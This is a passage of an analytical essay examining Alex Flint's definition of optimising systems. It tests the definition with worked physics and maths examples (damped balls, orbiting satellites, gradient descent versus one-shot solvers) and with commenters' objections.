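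Suppose that m is 1 kg, c is 0.5 kg/s and k is 10 newtons per metre, so each swing there and back takes about two seconds. If someone releases the ball 10 centimetres from the bottom, after 20 seconds it swings less than a millimetre from the bottom. According to *Damped Harmonic Oscillation*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas, the only reason to make drag proportional to velocity is to keep the equation linear, and air resistance usually grows with the square of the velocity. With that kind of drag the ball still settles, but its last small swings take much longer to die away.

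The size condition compares sets of states, so we also need to know what happens to many starting states at once. Take a small patch of the plane of position and velocity, and let every state in it evolve for the same time. Drag slows a fast ball more than a slow one, which squeezes the patch in the velocity direction. The rest of the motion shears the patch without changing its area. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, works this out for a damped pendulum, which obeys the same equation when its swings are small. The result is

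area after t seconds = starting area × exp(−ct/m).

With the numbers above, after 20 seconds the patch has exp(−10), or about 0.00005, of its original area.

The steepness k does not appear in this formula, so the patch still shrinks to 0.00005 of its area in 20 seconds if the bowl is turned upside down and the ball sits near the top of a dome, with k = −10. This assumes the dome is big enough for the equation to keep holding. But two balls released at rest a millimetre apart near the top are a centimetre apart one second later. The patch stretches into a sliver that thins faster than it lengthens. Rothman warns that contraction need not be simple, because a patch can stretch in one direction while it shrinks by more in another. A shrinking area is therefore not enough to show that a system is settling down. The ball in the bowl settles because drag shrinks the patch and the shape of the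 bowl keeps it from stretching.

Without friction, c is zero, so the area and the energy never change. *Section 1.4*, a chapter of course notes on systems that conserve energy, contains a short proof that such a ball has no attractor at the bottom. If it did, every nearby trajectory would keep its starting energy but also finish with the energy of a ball at rest at the bottom. All the nearby states would then have the same energy, but a ball that is higher up or moving faster has more.

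Gravity, which McShea and Babcock treat as the field that guides the ball, only partly explains why the ball settles at the bottom. Over a complete swing, the restoring force does no net work on average. It keeps bringing the ball back to the bottom, but the ball stops there only because drag turns its energy into heat.

Between the two extremes, the answer depends on how long someone watches. If c is 0.0001 kg/s, the patch loses 0.2 per cent of its area in 20 seconds and takes about 28 hours to shrink as much as the first patch did. In the first few minutes, this ball is hard to tell from one that will swing for ever.

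### From the bare ball to the ball with a robot

Flint could have added a condition to exclude the ball but chose not to, partly because, in Flint's view, people discover optimising systems more than they design them. The space of possible configurations is full of basins, and someone who wants a certain result can move the world into the right basin and then leave it alone. A farmer who plants a seed does this, and so does someone who nudges a boulder over the lip of a valley to get it to the valley floor. On this view, the boulder's valley belongs on the list of optimising systems because it is useful for getting the boulder to the bottom without supervision.

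The other reason is that Flint thinks the difference between systems that optimise and systems that don't is one of degree. The bare ball is robust to changes in its position and velocity but to little else. If someone reshaped it into a cube, it would stop rolling. Flint then adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot lifts the ball over it. The target set and the range of places where the ball can start are unchanged, but the system is robust to many more kinds of interference. Flint imagines a series of systems between these two, each more robust than the last.

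Flint acknowledges that the robot also adds ways to break the system with a microscopic change. Cutting a wire or flipping a single bit in its memory could disable it, and a small change to its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because most ways of disabling the robot leave the ball free to roll. If the robot stops working halfway up the hillside, the ball can still reach the bottom unless a barrier or the robot is in the way. Only a change that makes the robot work against the original target leaves the system worse off than a ball on its own.

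| Disturbance | Does the bare ball reach the bottom? | Does the ball with a robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves or pushes the ball within the valley | Yes | Yes |
| Someone builds a barrier across the slope | No | Yes |
| Someone reshapes the ball into a cube | No | Yes, if the robot can carry it |
| Someone cuts the robot's wires | There is no robot | Yes, unless there is also a barrier |
| Someone reverses the goal in the robot's code | There is no robot | No |

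A system that survived everything another did, and more, would clearly be more robust. The last row shows that neither system does so here. To rank the ball with a robot above the bare ball, we have to decide that barriers and cubes matter more than reversed goals. Most people would agree, but the definition doesn't include that judgement.

### Counting dimensions

Flint measures robustness by both the number of dimensions and the size of the disturbances, but the essay has no rule for weighing one against the other. The measure therefore doesn't determine whether a system that survives large disturbances of two kinds is more robust than one that survives small disturbances of twenty kinds.

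The number of dimensions is also a poor guide by itself. Suppose we describe the ball atom by atom, as Flint describes a computer. A one-kilogram iron ball has about 10²⁵ atoms, each with three coordinates for position and three for velocity. Slightly changing any one of these coordinates does not stop the ball from rolling to the bottom, so the ball is robust along about 6 × 10²⁵ dimensions. A two-kilogram ball is robust along twice as many, but nobody thinks it optimises twice as much.

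A commenter on the essay raised a similar difficulty with a metal bar, which tends towards an even temperature from almost any uneven one. The bar will still conduct heat if a small piece is removed, but removing an equally small piece of the computer that runs an AI could disable the AI. By that comparison the bar is more robust, although the commenter considered an AI that competently pursues complex goals a far more interesting optimiser. The commenter liked Flint's definition and wanted to add a measure of how interesting a case of optimisation is.

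Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that we can't measure perturbations sensibly without already knowing which part of the system is doing the optimising, and this seems to be the root of the problem. Flicking the switch that turns off a powerful AI is a physically tiny perturbation, but it turns a system that optimises strongly into one that doesn't optimise at all. If we knew the robot was the optimiser, we could test it by interfering with the ball and the valley while leaving the robot alone. But Flint's definition was meant to work without dividing the system into an optimiser and the thing it optimises, and the tree has no such division.

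Fragility may be a feature of today's computers rather than of optimisation in general. Another commenter noted that a well-designed AI should keep working if one of its servers failed or some data on a disk became corrupted. Flint agreed, and thought the best designs would have a core that returns to a stable configuration after damage, much as a tree regrows. Such a machine might rank above the metal bar, as it should. Today's computers would still rank below it, and so would people, who can die from the loss of a very small piece of brainstem.

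Robustness is only one possible measure of how strongly a system optimises. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page by a research group that works on the theory of agents, lists several, including how far a system moves up some ranking of states, how long it takes and, if the states have probabilities, how many bits of improbability it gains. The ball shows how different these measures can be. The states below a given energy cover an area of the plane proportional to that energy. In 20 seconds the ball with c = 0.5 loses all but about one part in 22,000 of its energy. If we rank lower-energy states higher and treat equal areas as equally probable, it gains roughly 14 bits.

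On a clear slope, a robot that stands by adds nothing to that figure. But if a barrier stops the ball five centimetres from the bottom, half its starting distance, the ball comes to rest with a quarter of its original energy and gains only two bits. The robot can lift it over the barrier and recover the remaining bits. Bits measure what a system achieves in one set of circumstances, whereas robustness depends on how many circumstances it can achieve that in. A better grading might combine the two by averaging the bits over a list of likely obstacles. Someone would still have to choose the obstacles, and if most were flipped bits in the robot's computer, the ball alone would rank first.

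### A black hole and a billiard table

Readers soon found other systems that must count as optimising if the ball does. Ngo, who credited the example to Ramana Kumar, another AI researcher, asked Flint whether a galaxy with a big black hole added in the middle would be optimising for a very big black hole.

Flint said yes, and added that a large planet near some smaller ones would also qualify if the smaller ones eventually collapsed into it. Flint compared the black hole to a ball rolling down a hill, since it doesn't seem alive and doesn't respond meaningfully to obstacles.

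The example's factual claim is less certain than either of them allowed. A star far from the black hole orbits the centre of the galaxy much as the Earth orbits the Sun, and it comes no closer unless something takes away its energy or deflects it. Gas near a black hole loses energy through friction and can spiral in, but most stars meet hardly any friction. As with the ball, attraction alone isn't enough, so a whole galaxy may not be a good example. Flint's planets avoid the problem because Flint stipulates that they collapse.

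Billiard balls are a more awkward case, because the essay used them as an example of what the definition excludes. If someone moves one ball while the others are rolling, they all come to rest in a different arrangement, so Flint concluded that a billiard table has no robust dimensions. A commenter then proposed a different target set, which contains every arrangement in which all the balls are at rest. The balls reach this set from almost any starting state, and they still reach it if someone pushes one of them, though they stop in different places. Flint accepted that the table is an optimising system in this sense, "just like a ball rolling down a hill".

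Flint could hardly have refused, because the essay counts a tree as an optimising system even though its target set contains an enormous number of full-grown shapes and cutting off a branch changes which of them it reaches. The exclusion of billiards must therefore have depended on taking one particular arrangement of the balls as the target. With the wider target, the billiard table tolerates changes in more dimensions than the ball in the valley does. Sixteen balls on a flat table have 32 coordinates of position and 32 of velocity, and the table tolerates changes to all 64, while one ball on the surface of a valley has four coordinates in total.

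Flint wrote to Ngo that, because black holes qualify, the definition "isn't yet a very good definition of what agency is". In the exchange about billiards, Flint added that the essay was meant to get away from the idea that optimisation always involves an agent acting on something else. In both replies, Flint concedes that the definition won't single out things with goals, but doesn't settle what else it is for.

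### Is it worth accepting the ball?

Dovetail accepts that the ball is an optimiser. It defines an optimising system as one whose states move up a given ranking, and a ball losing energy in a bowl clearly does this. Its page *Defining optimization* has a heading for "attractors as boring optimization", and the group holds that attractors are optimisers but that agents are the more interesting class. It grants that very simple systems with attractors are not what people have in mind, since optimisation interests people because it seems surprising or impressive.

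This is a reasonable way to build a theory, and biologists do something like it when they classify a virus and a whale by the same principles of heredity. But it postpones the cyberneticists' original problem, which was to explain what trying is by describing how things move. Dovetail's page distinguishes agents from the ball by describing them as "trying" to bring about changes, with the word in quotation marks. If the broad category includes the ball and only that word separates out the agents, the theory still hasn't explained what trying is.

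Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sketched in the comments how an account of agents might use Flint's definition as a component. A task is an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces a system that optimises for that target. The object's intelligence is more general the more tasks it can solve, the more varied they are and the better it does on each. The robot solves the task of getting a ball past a barrier, and a more capable robot would solve many unrelated tasks as well. Flint liked the idea. Shah saw that it still admitted too much, since an accounting program and its user together form a system that tends towards correct accounts. As a possible repair, Shah suggested requiring that the system keep its target when the user behaves differently.

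In a review of the essay, Kosoy was more critical of the broad category. Kosoy argued that if we worried about "optimisation risks" in general, we would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, which optimises for higher temperatures. We would also have to include vacuum decay, a hypothetical disaster in which a particle accelerator creates a bubble of a more stable kind of empty space that expands and destroys everything it reaches. These dangers need very different solutions from one another and from AI, so grouping them together does little to help anyone prevent them.

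The examples are better than they first appear, because a pandemic, unlike a ball in a bowl, can reshape the world, and that power was what interested Flint. The dangers are also alike in that a small push back achieves little once the process is well under way. Stamping out one cluster of cases in the middle of an epidemic, for example, doesn't end it. But this is a lesson about feedback and thresholds, which people who work on epidemics or the climate already know without calling either an optimiser. Kosoy's objection therefore succeeds against treating "optimising system" as a category of danger, but it doesn't show that the ball should be left out of a category meant for mathematical study. Kosoy welcomed the use of dynamical systems theory to study AI.

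Kosoy distinguishes agents by their ability to learn, which lets them steer any of a class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which world they are in. A ball can roll to the bottom of many different bowls, but it does not learn. If a bowl has a shallow dip halfway down, a ball that rolls into the dip slowly will stay there every time someone repeats the experiment. An agent that wanted the ball at the lowest point could discover that the dip was not the bottom and carry the ball past it the next time.

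## 2020: the satellite, which stays in orbit but does not return to it

*The ground of optimization* does not count a satellite in orbit as an optimising system. A satellite can circle the Earth for years, but if someone changes its position or velocity, it takes up a different orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. The ball in the valley does count, because it returns after a push. Flint also contrasts the satellite with the billiard balls, where a slight push can soon change every ball's path. A slight push on a satellite has modest, predictable effects that are permanent.

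### A push of ten metres a second

Suppose a satellite is on a circular orbit with a radius of 7,000 km, measured from the centre of the Earth. That puts it about 620 km above the ground. For now, suppose also that there is no air up there and that the Earth is a perfect sphere. The speed on a circular orbit of radius r is

v = √(μ/r),

where μ, about 398,600 km³/s², measures the strength of the Earth's gravity. The satellite therefore moves at 7.546 km/s and takes 97 minutes to go round.

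Something now pushes it forwards and adds 10 m/s to its speed. The new orbit is an ellipse. Half the ellipse's longest diameter is its semi-major axis, a, which depends on where the satellite is and how fast it is moving:

1/a = 2/r − v²/μ.

When the speed v is 7.556 km/s, the semi-major axis a is about 7,018.6 km, 18.6 km more than before. The new elliptical orbit touches the old circle at the point of the push and rises about 37 km above it on the far side of the Earth.

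The forward push puts the satellite in a larger orbit, which takes 23 seconds longer, so the satellite falls behind. When it returns to the point of the push, an identical unpushed satellite is about 175 km ahead. The gap grows by the same amount on every revolution and reaches 2,600 km after a day. After 17 days the unpushed satellite has gained a whole lap and the two are level, and then the gap opens again.

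Once per revolution, the satellite passes through the point where it was pushed, but each time it is moving 10 m/s too fast for its old orbit.

The textbook *Orbital Mechanics* describes an orbit with six numbers, which give its size, shape and orientation and the satellite's position along it. When only the Earth's central pull acts on the satellite, all of them except the position are constant. A push changes some of these five numbers, which then stay constant at their new values.

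### A clock and a running track

Flint's essay is inconsistent about the satellite. Flint says in one section that the satellite has no target set. But a later section, on dynamical systems theory, gives "a satellite in orbit" as an example of a limit cycle, and describes a limit cycle as a loop of states that all belong to the target set. If the later section were right, the satellite would have a target set and might well count as an optimising system.

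A limit cycle is a closed loop of states with at least one other trajectory that spirals towards it or away from it. The relevant kind here attracts all nearby trajectories, as in a pendulum clock. Friction takes energy from the pendulum on every swing, and the clock's mechanism replaces it with a small push. Suppose friction takes 1 per cent of the pendulum's energy per swing and the mechanism always adds one unit. The pendulum settles at 100 units, where the loss equals the gain. If someone knocks it up to 150 units, it loses 1.5 on the next swing and gains only 1. The excess over 100 shrinks by 1 per cent with each swing, so after 500 swings only about a third of a unit is left.

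The satellite's excess of 18.6 km doesn't shrink. Its old orbit is one of many neighbouring closed loops, and a small push moves the satellite onto another, where it stays. Mathematicians call such an orbit neutrally stable because the small change in the path neither grows nor dies away.

After the knock, the clock's pendulum regains its normal swing, but it may stay slightly out of step with an undisturbed clock. A limit cycle draws a system back to the same loop but doesn't restore its timing. The satellite doesn't recover its original orbit or its timing.

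Lecture slides from the Santa Fe Institute (2018) state that "attractors exist only in dissipative systems", meaning systems whose motion shrinks regions of state space. The idealised satellite isn't dissipative, and like the ball without friction, it keeps its energy. The push added about 75 kilojoules per kilogram of satellite, and the satellite can't return to its old orbit unless something removes that energy. The physics therefore supports Flint's exclusion but contradicts the remark about limit cycles. The essay could have avoided this mistake by using a clock as its example, without weakening its argument.

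Bedau makes a similar slip. He counts the steady swing of a frictionless pendulum as an equilibrium state and says that equilibrium systems are persistent and plastic with respect to such states. This is true of a pendulum with friction, but a frictionless one permanently swings wider after a push. Bedau's argument against Nagel still holds, because the marble example is enough to support it. Perhaps both writers slipped because very regular motion looks as though something is regulating it.

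### Easier targets

Nothing restores the original orbit, so one might try a broader target, such as any orbit that doesn't hit the ground. The satellite would need a forward push of more than 3.1 km/s to escape the Earth, or a backward push of nearly 180 m/s to hit it, so a push of 10 m/s leaves it within this target.

But no satellite enters this target set from outside. A rock that arrives from deep space either hits the Earth or swings past and leaves as fast as it came. Only states already in a lasting orbit lead to one, so the basin and the target set are the same, as they were for the bottle cap.

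A target between the two extremes fails in the same way. Suppose the target is every orbit that stays within 50 km of the original radius. A push of 10 m/s leaves the satellite in the target set, but a push of 20 m/s takes it 75 km out on the far side, and it goes that far out on every later revolution. This target is much smaller than the set of all lasting orbits, and its basin is correspondingly smaller.

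To make the satellite an optimising system, we have to change the forces that act on it, because no choice of target is enough. A region of states in the satellite's six dimensions of position and velocity keeps its volume, just as the frictionless ball's patch keeps its area, so the states can't all move into a smaller region and stay there.

### Air, thrusters and a weight in a shell

A reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under Flint's essay, pointed out that other forces also act on real satellites. Air drag takes energy from a satellite in a low orbit, so it gradually sinks and eventually comes down. If the target is wreckage on the ground, the satellite tends towards it as the ball tends towards the valley floor, and a modest push only changes how long this takes. Drag also brings a satellite that has been pushed higher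 back to about its old height, but the satellite then keeps sinking.

The reader also mentioned the pressure of sunlight, but this slows a satellite very little, because it pushes the satellite forwards for about half of each orbit and backwards for the other half. The argument therefore works best for low orbits. At 620 km, drag from the thin air usually takes years or decades to bring a satellite down, and it has almost no effect on a navigation satellite at 20,000 km.

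Many satellites carry thrusters to keep them in a chosen orbit. The reader observed that if the thrusters are part of the system, the satellite tends towards that orbit, and drag is a perturbation that it overcomes. If the target is instead wreckage, drag is part of the system and the thrusters are the perturbation. The satellite may behave the same way under both descriptions.

The thrusters cannot return the satellite to its orbit alone. Operators have to predict its motion to plan its manoeuvres and the propellant for them, according to a survey article in the French technical encyclopaedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur. So the system that returns to its orbit often includes a ground station with people in it. To undo the push of 10 m/s, operators can slow the satellite by the same amount when it next passes the point where the two orbits touch. That restores the orbit but leaves the satellite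 175 km behind where it would have been. To catch up, it has to brake a little more, drop into a shorter orbit for a while and then speed up again.

Each correction also uses propellant. If the satellite has a mass of 500 kg and its exhaust leaves at 2.2 km/s, changing its velocity by 10 m/s takes about 2.3 kg. With 23 kg in the tank, the operators can undo about ten such pushes, or fewer if they also use propellant to catch up. After each recovery, the satellite is back on its orbit but closer to the edge of its basin than it was before the push.

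Unlike Flint, engineers use "perturbation" for any of the weaker forces that act alongside the Earth's central pull, including forces that never stop. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, the most important comes from the flattening of the Earth, which slowly turns the plane of an orbit. Some missions depend on this effect, and their operators choose an orbit whose plane turns once a year, so that the satellite always crosses a given latitude at about the same local solar time. This perturbation helps to keep the satellite where they want it, and it would be odd to treat the Earth's shape as outside a system that contains the Earth.

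Lange (1964) studied a satellite made of a weight falling freely inside a hollow shell. The shell shields the weight from drag, and jets on the shell make it follow the weight. If the air slows the shell slightly, the jets correct for it and the satellite keeps to its orbit. If something pushes the weight, the weight takes up a new orbit, as any satellite without thrusters would, and the shell follows it. The shell tends towards the weight, but the weight doesn't tend towards anything, so whether the satellite returns to its old orbit depends on which part is pushed.

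The Johns Hopkins reader thought it curious that the choice of boundary could change the verdict. Flint can fairly reply to much of this that a satellite with a working ground station is a different system from one without, and that different verdicts on them are no stranger than different verdicts on a valley with and without a robot. One of Flint's wordings also requires a closed system. If we apply it strictly, the air, the thrusters and the operators are all inside the boundary. That leaves only one course of events to judge, in which the satellite keeps to its orbit until the propellant runs out and then comes down.

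That still leaves two choices. The first is how long to watch, since the story contains two targets, the chosen orbit for the first few years and the wreckage at the end. The second is which perturbations count, as with the ball and the robot, because once everything that acts on the satellite is inside the system, a perturbation can only be an imagined change from outside.

### Is the exclusion a mistake?

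Excluding the satellite is a false negative only if the satellite seems to optimise. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* notes that there is no accepted formal definition of optimisation, and that people tend to feel they know it when they see it.

Engineers and a rocket put a satellite into orbit, but the satellite itself may seem to be optimising because it stays in a rare and useful condition. Most things that people throw into the air come down within seconds, while a satellite stays up for years on a path that somebody chose. The Moon also stays up, though nobody put it there, and few people would say that it is optimising its distance from the Earth. Anyone who feels differently about the satellite is probably thinking of what its builders wanted.

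A definition of optimisation that required a system only to stay in a small set of states, whether or not it would return after a push, would include the satellite and the Moon. It would also include the capped bottle and the rock on the beach, which stay as they are at least as reliably. A definition based on motion could hardly include the satellite without including the others.

Flint seems right to exclude a satellite that merely coasts, but the definition's treatment of a satellite in thin air is harder to accept. Under the definition, a broken satellite slowly sinking towards the atmosphere is an optimising system whose target is its own wreckage, while a working satellite coasting high above the air is not optimising its orbit. Their owners would describe the two the other way round. The falling satellite is like the ball in the valley, so anyone who accepts the ball as a weak optimiser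 has to accept the satellite too.

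## 2020: one-shot solvers, and goals with no place to settle

A program whose only purpose is to find the lowest point of a function is a much clearer case of optimisation than a satellite, about which people can reasonably disagree. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment under Flint's essay that some of these programs never move step by step towards a target.

Wentworth's example was a program that minimises convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl. A smooth convex function is lowest where its slope is zero, so the program works out a formula for the slope, solves for the point where it is zero, and prints that point. It never holds an estimate that it gradually improves. Wentworth asked whether there was any argument for not calling it an optimiser.

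### Two ways to find the bottom of a curve

The function f(x) = (x − 3)² is lowest at x = 3. Flint's square-root program uses a method called gradient descent. Here the slope is 2(x − 3), so with a step size of 0.1 the rule is

new x = x − 0.1 × 2(x − 3).

Each step multiplies the error, x − 3, by 0.8. From a first guess of 0, the estimates are 0.6, 1.08, 1.46 and so on, approaching 3. If someone adds 5 to the estimate partway through, the gap between this run and an undisturbed one also shrinks by a fifth at each step. Thirty steps after the addition, the gap is 5 × 0.8³⁰, or about 0.006.

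The one-shot method starts by multiplying out the function, which gives x² − 6x + 9. This has the form ax² + bx + c, with a = 1 and b = −6. The slope is 2ax + b, which is zero at

x = −b/2a = 3.

Suppose someone changes b to −16 after the program has read it but before it divides. The program prints 8, which is also wrong by 5, and the answer never changes.

This comparison is a little biased against the formula, because b is part of the problem and gradient descent's estimate is not. Changing b to −16 in the gradient descent program makes it settle at 8 too. A fairer test is to change a number that the one-shot program computes, such as −b, which is 6. Changing that 6 to 16 still makes the program print 8, so the two programs still differ.

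### Flint's reply

Flint answered first that solvers without iteration are very rare in practice. Gaussian elimination can solve a set of linear equations without iteration, by subtracting one equation from another until a single unknown is left. But Flint held that it is so unstable that people usually use the singular value decomposition (SVD), an iterative way of splitting a matrix into simpler parts. For polynomial equations, they usually build a matrix and find its eigenvalues, which also takes iteration. Even the quadratic formula contains a square root, which computers typically find by successive approximation. Flint added that the iteration is important, since much of the other work is rearranging the problem so that the iteration can handle it.

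Flint was wrong about linear equations, because one-shot methods for solving them are common. Standard software solves ordinary systems by Gaussian elimination, reordering the equations as it goes to keep rounding errors small.

Wentworth replied that the iterative part often solves a different problem from the one posed. For example, the function x³/3 − x² − x has a local minimum at 1 + √2, where its slope, x² − 2x − 1, is zero. A program could find √2 by Flint's method and then add 1. It would recover if someone changed its estimate of √2 during the iteration, but if someone changed the 1 to a 5 before the addition, it would print 6.41 and not correct the error. Wentworth thought this might matter for AI, because a system could iterate on many small problems and combine the results in a single pass. Giving each small process the right target might then not be enough to give the whole system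 the right one.

Flint conceded that one-shot methods are optimisation by any normal use of the word, so the definition doesn't match normal use. Flint was mainly interested in processes that drive the world towards a target and keep doing so despite perturbations, which Flint considered central to AI and agency. The term "optimizing system" might not be quite right for them, but it seemed close enough. Flint gave the example of flipping a bit during a computation. In Gaussian elimination the resulting error keeps growing, whereas in an SVD the iteration drives it back to zero.

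A small example supports most of the first claim. We can solve 2x + y = 5 and x + 3y = 10 by subtracting half the first equation from the second. This leaves 2.5y = 7.5, so y is 3 and x is 1. If someone changes the 7.5 to 10, the method gives y = 4 and x = 0.5. The error persists, though it doesn't grow in this example.

The second claim fails for the usual programs. The QR algorithm, the standard way to find eigenvalues, repeatedly replaces the matrix with another that has the same eigenvalues, until the program can read them off. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. If someone adds 1 to a number on the diagonal halfway through, that sum is too large by 1 at every later step, and so is the sum of the eigenvalues the program reports. The usual SVD programs also overwrite their matrix as they go, so they converge on the answer for the altered matrix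 instead of the original.

Iteration therefore isn't enough for recovery. Gradient descent recovers because at every step it checks its estimate against the original function, which the disturbance didn't change. Programmers can add a similar check to a one-shot method. If we put the wrong answer, x = 0.5 and y = 4, back into the original equations, the first holds but the second gives 12.5 instead of 10. Solving the same equations for this discrepancy gives a correction of +0.5 to x and −1 to y, which restores the right answer. Flint can still base the definition on error correction, but the fact that many practical solvers iterate is only weak evidence that they correct errors.

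### The answer in the output register

Another commenter thought Flint didn't need to concede anything, because the one-shot solver meets the definition. The configuration space can be the possible contents of the register (a small store inside a computer that holds one number) where the answer will go. The register can hold any number before the program runs and holds 3 afterwards, so the basin is every number and the target set is just 3.

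Wentworth objected that the same argument works for any deterministic program with an output. A program whose only instruction is to write 7 also takes the register from any number to one number. Asked whether every program was then an optimiser, the commenter replied, "Pretty much, yes," according to the definition as given. The commenter added that the definition could not rank an iterative program above the one that writes 7, and that a fixed output was if anything more optimised because it arrived sooner. Wentworth answered that the one-shot solver is an optimiser in a much stronger sense than a random program, and that a definition ought to capture that sense.

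Requiring a program to correct errors would not separate the program that writes 7 from Flint's square-root program. Both programs stop, and if someone changes the answer afterwards, the change stays. The square-root program would keep correcting its answer if it ran forever, but so would a program that wrote 7 over and over.

Flint also couldn't distinguish the two programs by insisting that the state include the computer's whole memory, because each program has one variable that anyone can safely overwrite. As Flint says, the square-root program is robust only to changes in its current estimate. The program that writes 7 is robust to changes in its output register, as long as they come before it writes.

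If the definition requires a system to recover from changes to its intermediate results, it wrongly excludes the one-shot solver. If it requires recovery only from changes to the output register, it includes the solver, but also every program that prints a fixed answer.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Selection vs Control*, a 2019 essay by Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. A commenter asked why the program's initial state could not serve as the starting point. Wentworth replied that the initial states might not overlap with the target at all, in which case the target would not be a smaller part of the basin. A finished program that holds the right answer goes on holding it, so we can easily fix this by adding those finished states to the basin, but the same fix works equally well for the program that writes 7.

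### Changing the problem instead of the run

Another way to test a solver is to change the problem before it starts and check whether its answer changes to match. The formula −b/2a gives 10 for (x − 10)² and −1 for 2(x + 1)². A program that always writes 3 gives the correct answer for (x − 3)² but not for the other two. In the register exchange, nothing distinguished that program from the solver.

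The commenter had made a similar suggestion, to run the solver in a loop and include the input in the state. The target set then contains every pairing of a function with its solution. Suppose there are 1,000 possible functions, each with a different lowest point, and 1,000 possible answers. Of the million pairings, 1,000 are correct. The solver reaches a correct pairing for every function, but the program that always writes 3 does so for only one function in 1,000.

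By this test, the formula can do better than gradient descent. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on ax² + bx + c multiplies the error by 1 − 0.2a at each step. If a is 12, this factor is −1.4, so each estimate is further from the answer than the last. Gradient descent tolerates changes to its estimate, but changing the problem in this way can make it fail, whereas the formula works for every positive a.

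The test excludes programs that are right by luck, but not everything Wentworth wanted to exclude. A program that doubles its input n always reaches the pairing of n with 2n. If any rule can define the correct pairings, every deterministic program passes. Requiring the correct answer to minimise some function doesn't help much, because y = 2n minimises (y − 2n)².

Someone therefore has to choose the class of problems before the test begins. An engineer can do this for a solver, since its users know what it is for, but nobody has given a tree a problem to solve. Varying the problem avoids the dilemma when there is an independent reason to choose one class of problems over another. But whether a system optimises then no longer depends only on how it moves in a single run. In this respect the test resembles Sommerhoff's directive correlation, in which, for example, a gun's aim has to suit the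 plane's course but nothing has to correct the shot. Kosoy's requirement that an agent succeed in many environments is a stricter test of the same general kind.

### Does optimisation need time?

Wentworth also had a more general objection. The problem of finding the x that maximises f(x) doesn't involve time, and Wentworth thought it would be very surprising if a definition of optimisation had to involve it. Wentworth listed other cases where nothing improves over time, including a system that tests many candidates in parallel and selects the best.

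Suppose 101 computers each evaluate (x − 3)² at one of the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, and the system then picks the number that gave the lowest result. It finds 3 without ever improving an estimate. If one computer fails to report, the answer is unchanged in 100 cases out of 101, and wrong by 0.1 in the other. The system withstands this damage because it has many independent parts, and it doesn't need to return to anything.

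Wentworth's list also included the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems with linear constraints. It is a weaker example because the usual version moves from one candidate to the next and never makes the value worse.

The commenter who proposed the register pointed out that Flint's definition concerns physical processes, and any physical solver takes time to get from its start to its answer. This seems right, even when the problem itself doesn't involve time. But it only shows that every solver has a before and an after, which is also true of the program that writes 7.

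Another commenter proposed calling something a "maximiser" if it finds the highest value of a function, with no reference to time, and an "optimiser" if it starts from one state and finds a better one. A procedure that gets stuck at a local maximum would then be an optimiser but not a maximiser. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer Flint's original question about what makes an algorithm an optimisation algorithm. The formula −b/2a is one by ordinary standards, and the proposal only renames it a maximiser.

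David Manheim, who had written a series of posts following up Demski's essay, already had a category for Wentworth's case, which he called "direct solution". A one-shot optimiser relies entirely on an internal model instead of iterating. Manheim thought Flint's account was compatible with this and needed only a slight extension.

The formula is quick but fragile because, as Manheim describes it, the program relies on a complete description of the function. It needs only one attempt, but any mistake in the description carries over into the answer. A commenter on Demski's essay compared search to estimating an area by adding up many thin trapezoids, and direct calculation to finding the area exactly by calculus. On that view, people search when they haven't yet worked out how to calculate the answer. It would then be odd to call a program an optimiser while it searched for the answer, but not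 once its programmer had found the formula.

### Plans that run only once

Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* splits the idea of an optimisation process into several related concepts. Two of these are selection, which compares candidates before choosing one, and control, which steers as it goes. Systems that use explicit formulae are hard to classify under this division too. Demski suggests that a guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and plan by such formulae, though he is unsure whether real missiles do. Such a missile would reason about how to reach an objective without comparing any options, so it would not be a selection process. Flint's definition covers the missile because the missile corrects its course in flight.

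A planner that calculates once and then acts without looking is the harder case for Flint's definition. *Control vs Selection*, a later post that takes up Demski's distinction, describes considering a few blueprints for a house and building only one. Flint's builders might choose their blueprint this way, but they would also replace a wall that someone removed overnight. Suppose a robot instead works out every movement in advance and carries out the plan with its sensors switched off. If nobody interferes, it builds the same house. If someone removes a wall, it still lowers the roof as planned, with the wall missing. The robot has clearly optimised something in choosing the design and the movements, yet the definition excludes it.

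Shah gave a reason to think that such planners matter less than robust ones. The real world is complex and noisy, so most economically useful tasks require a system that can cope with disturbances. For example, a robot that walks ten metres with its sensors off and its heading five degrees out misses its charging point by nearly 90 centimetres. This argument shows that one-shot plans often fail, but a plan that fails in a noisy world may still be the product of optimisation. Some one-shot plans also succeed, as when the snake in Rosenblueth and colleagues' essay catches the frog.

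Other planners recover from setbacks on the way to a goal but don't maintain the result. A climber who wants to stand on a summit may go round a rockfall, wait out a storm, reach the top, and then go home. The summit isn't an attractor, because the climber leaves it. If the definition is just the standard notion of an attractor, as Kosoy held, it excludes the climb. But one of Flint's wordings refers to perturbations "during the optimization process", and the climb may qualify under that wording because the climber recovers from setbacks on the way up.

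We could also choose the target "the climber has been to the top", which stays true after the descent. The state would then have to include a record of the past, perhaps in the climber's memory. This redescription gives the right answer, but we chose it because we already knew what the climber wanted.

Sometimes the result persists without any help. An engineer might calculate the one place where a small hole will make a dam collapse, drill it, and leave. The water then floods the valley and stays there, much as the ball in Flint's example stays at the bottom. The definition includes this system, but it would also include it if a falling rock had made the hole, so the engineer's calculation, the part that most resembles optimisation, doesn't affect whether the system qualifies.

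### The chess-set keeper

One reader disliked the rule that the basin must be larger than the target set, because it excludes goals of keeping things as they are. The reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible. Once something disturbs the pieces, the AI no longer cares about them. The pieces end up in position only if they are already there, so the target set and the basin are the same. The rule therefore excludes this AI for the same reason Flint excluded the bottle cap, even though the AI might lock the doors, catch a falling lamp and persuade a visitor not to play.

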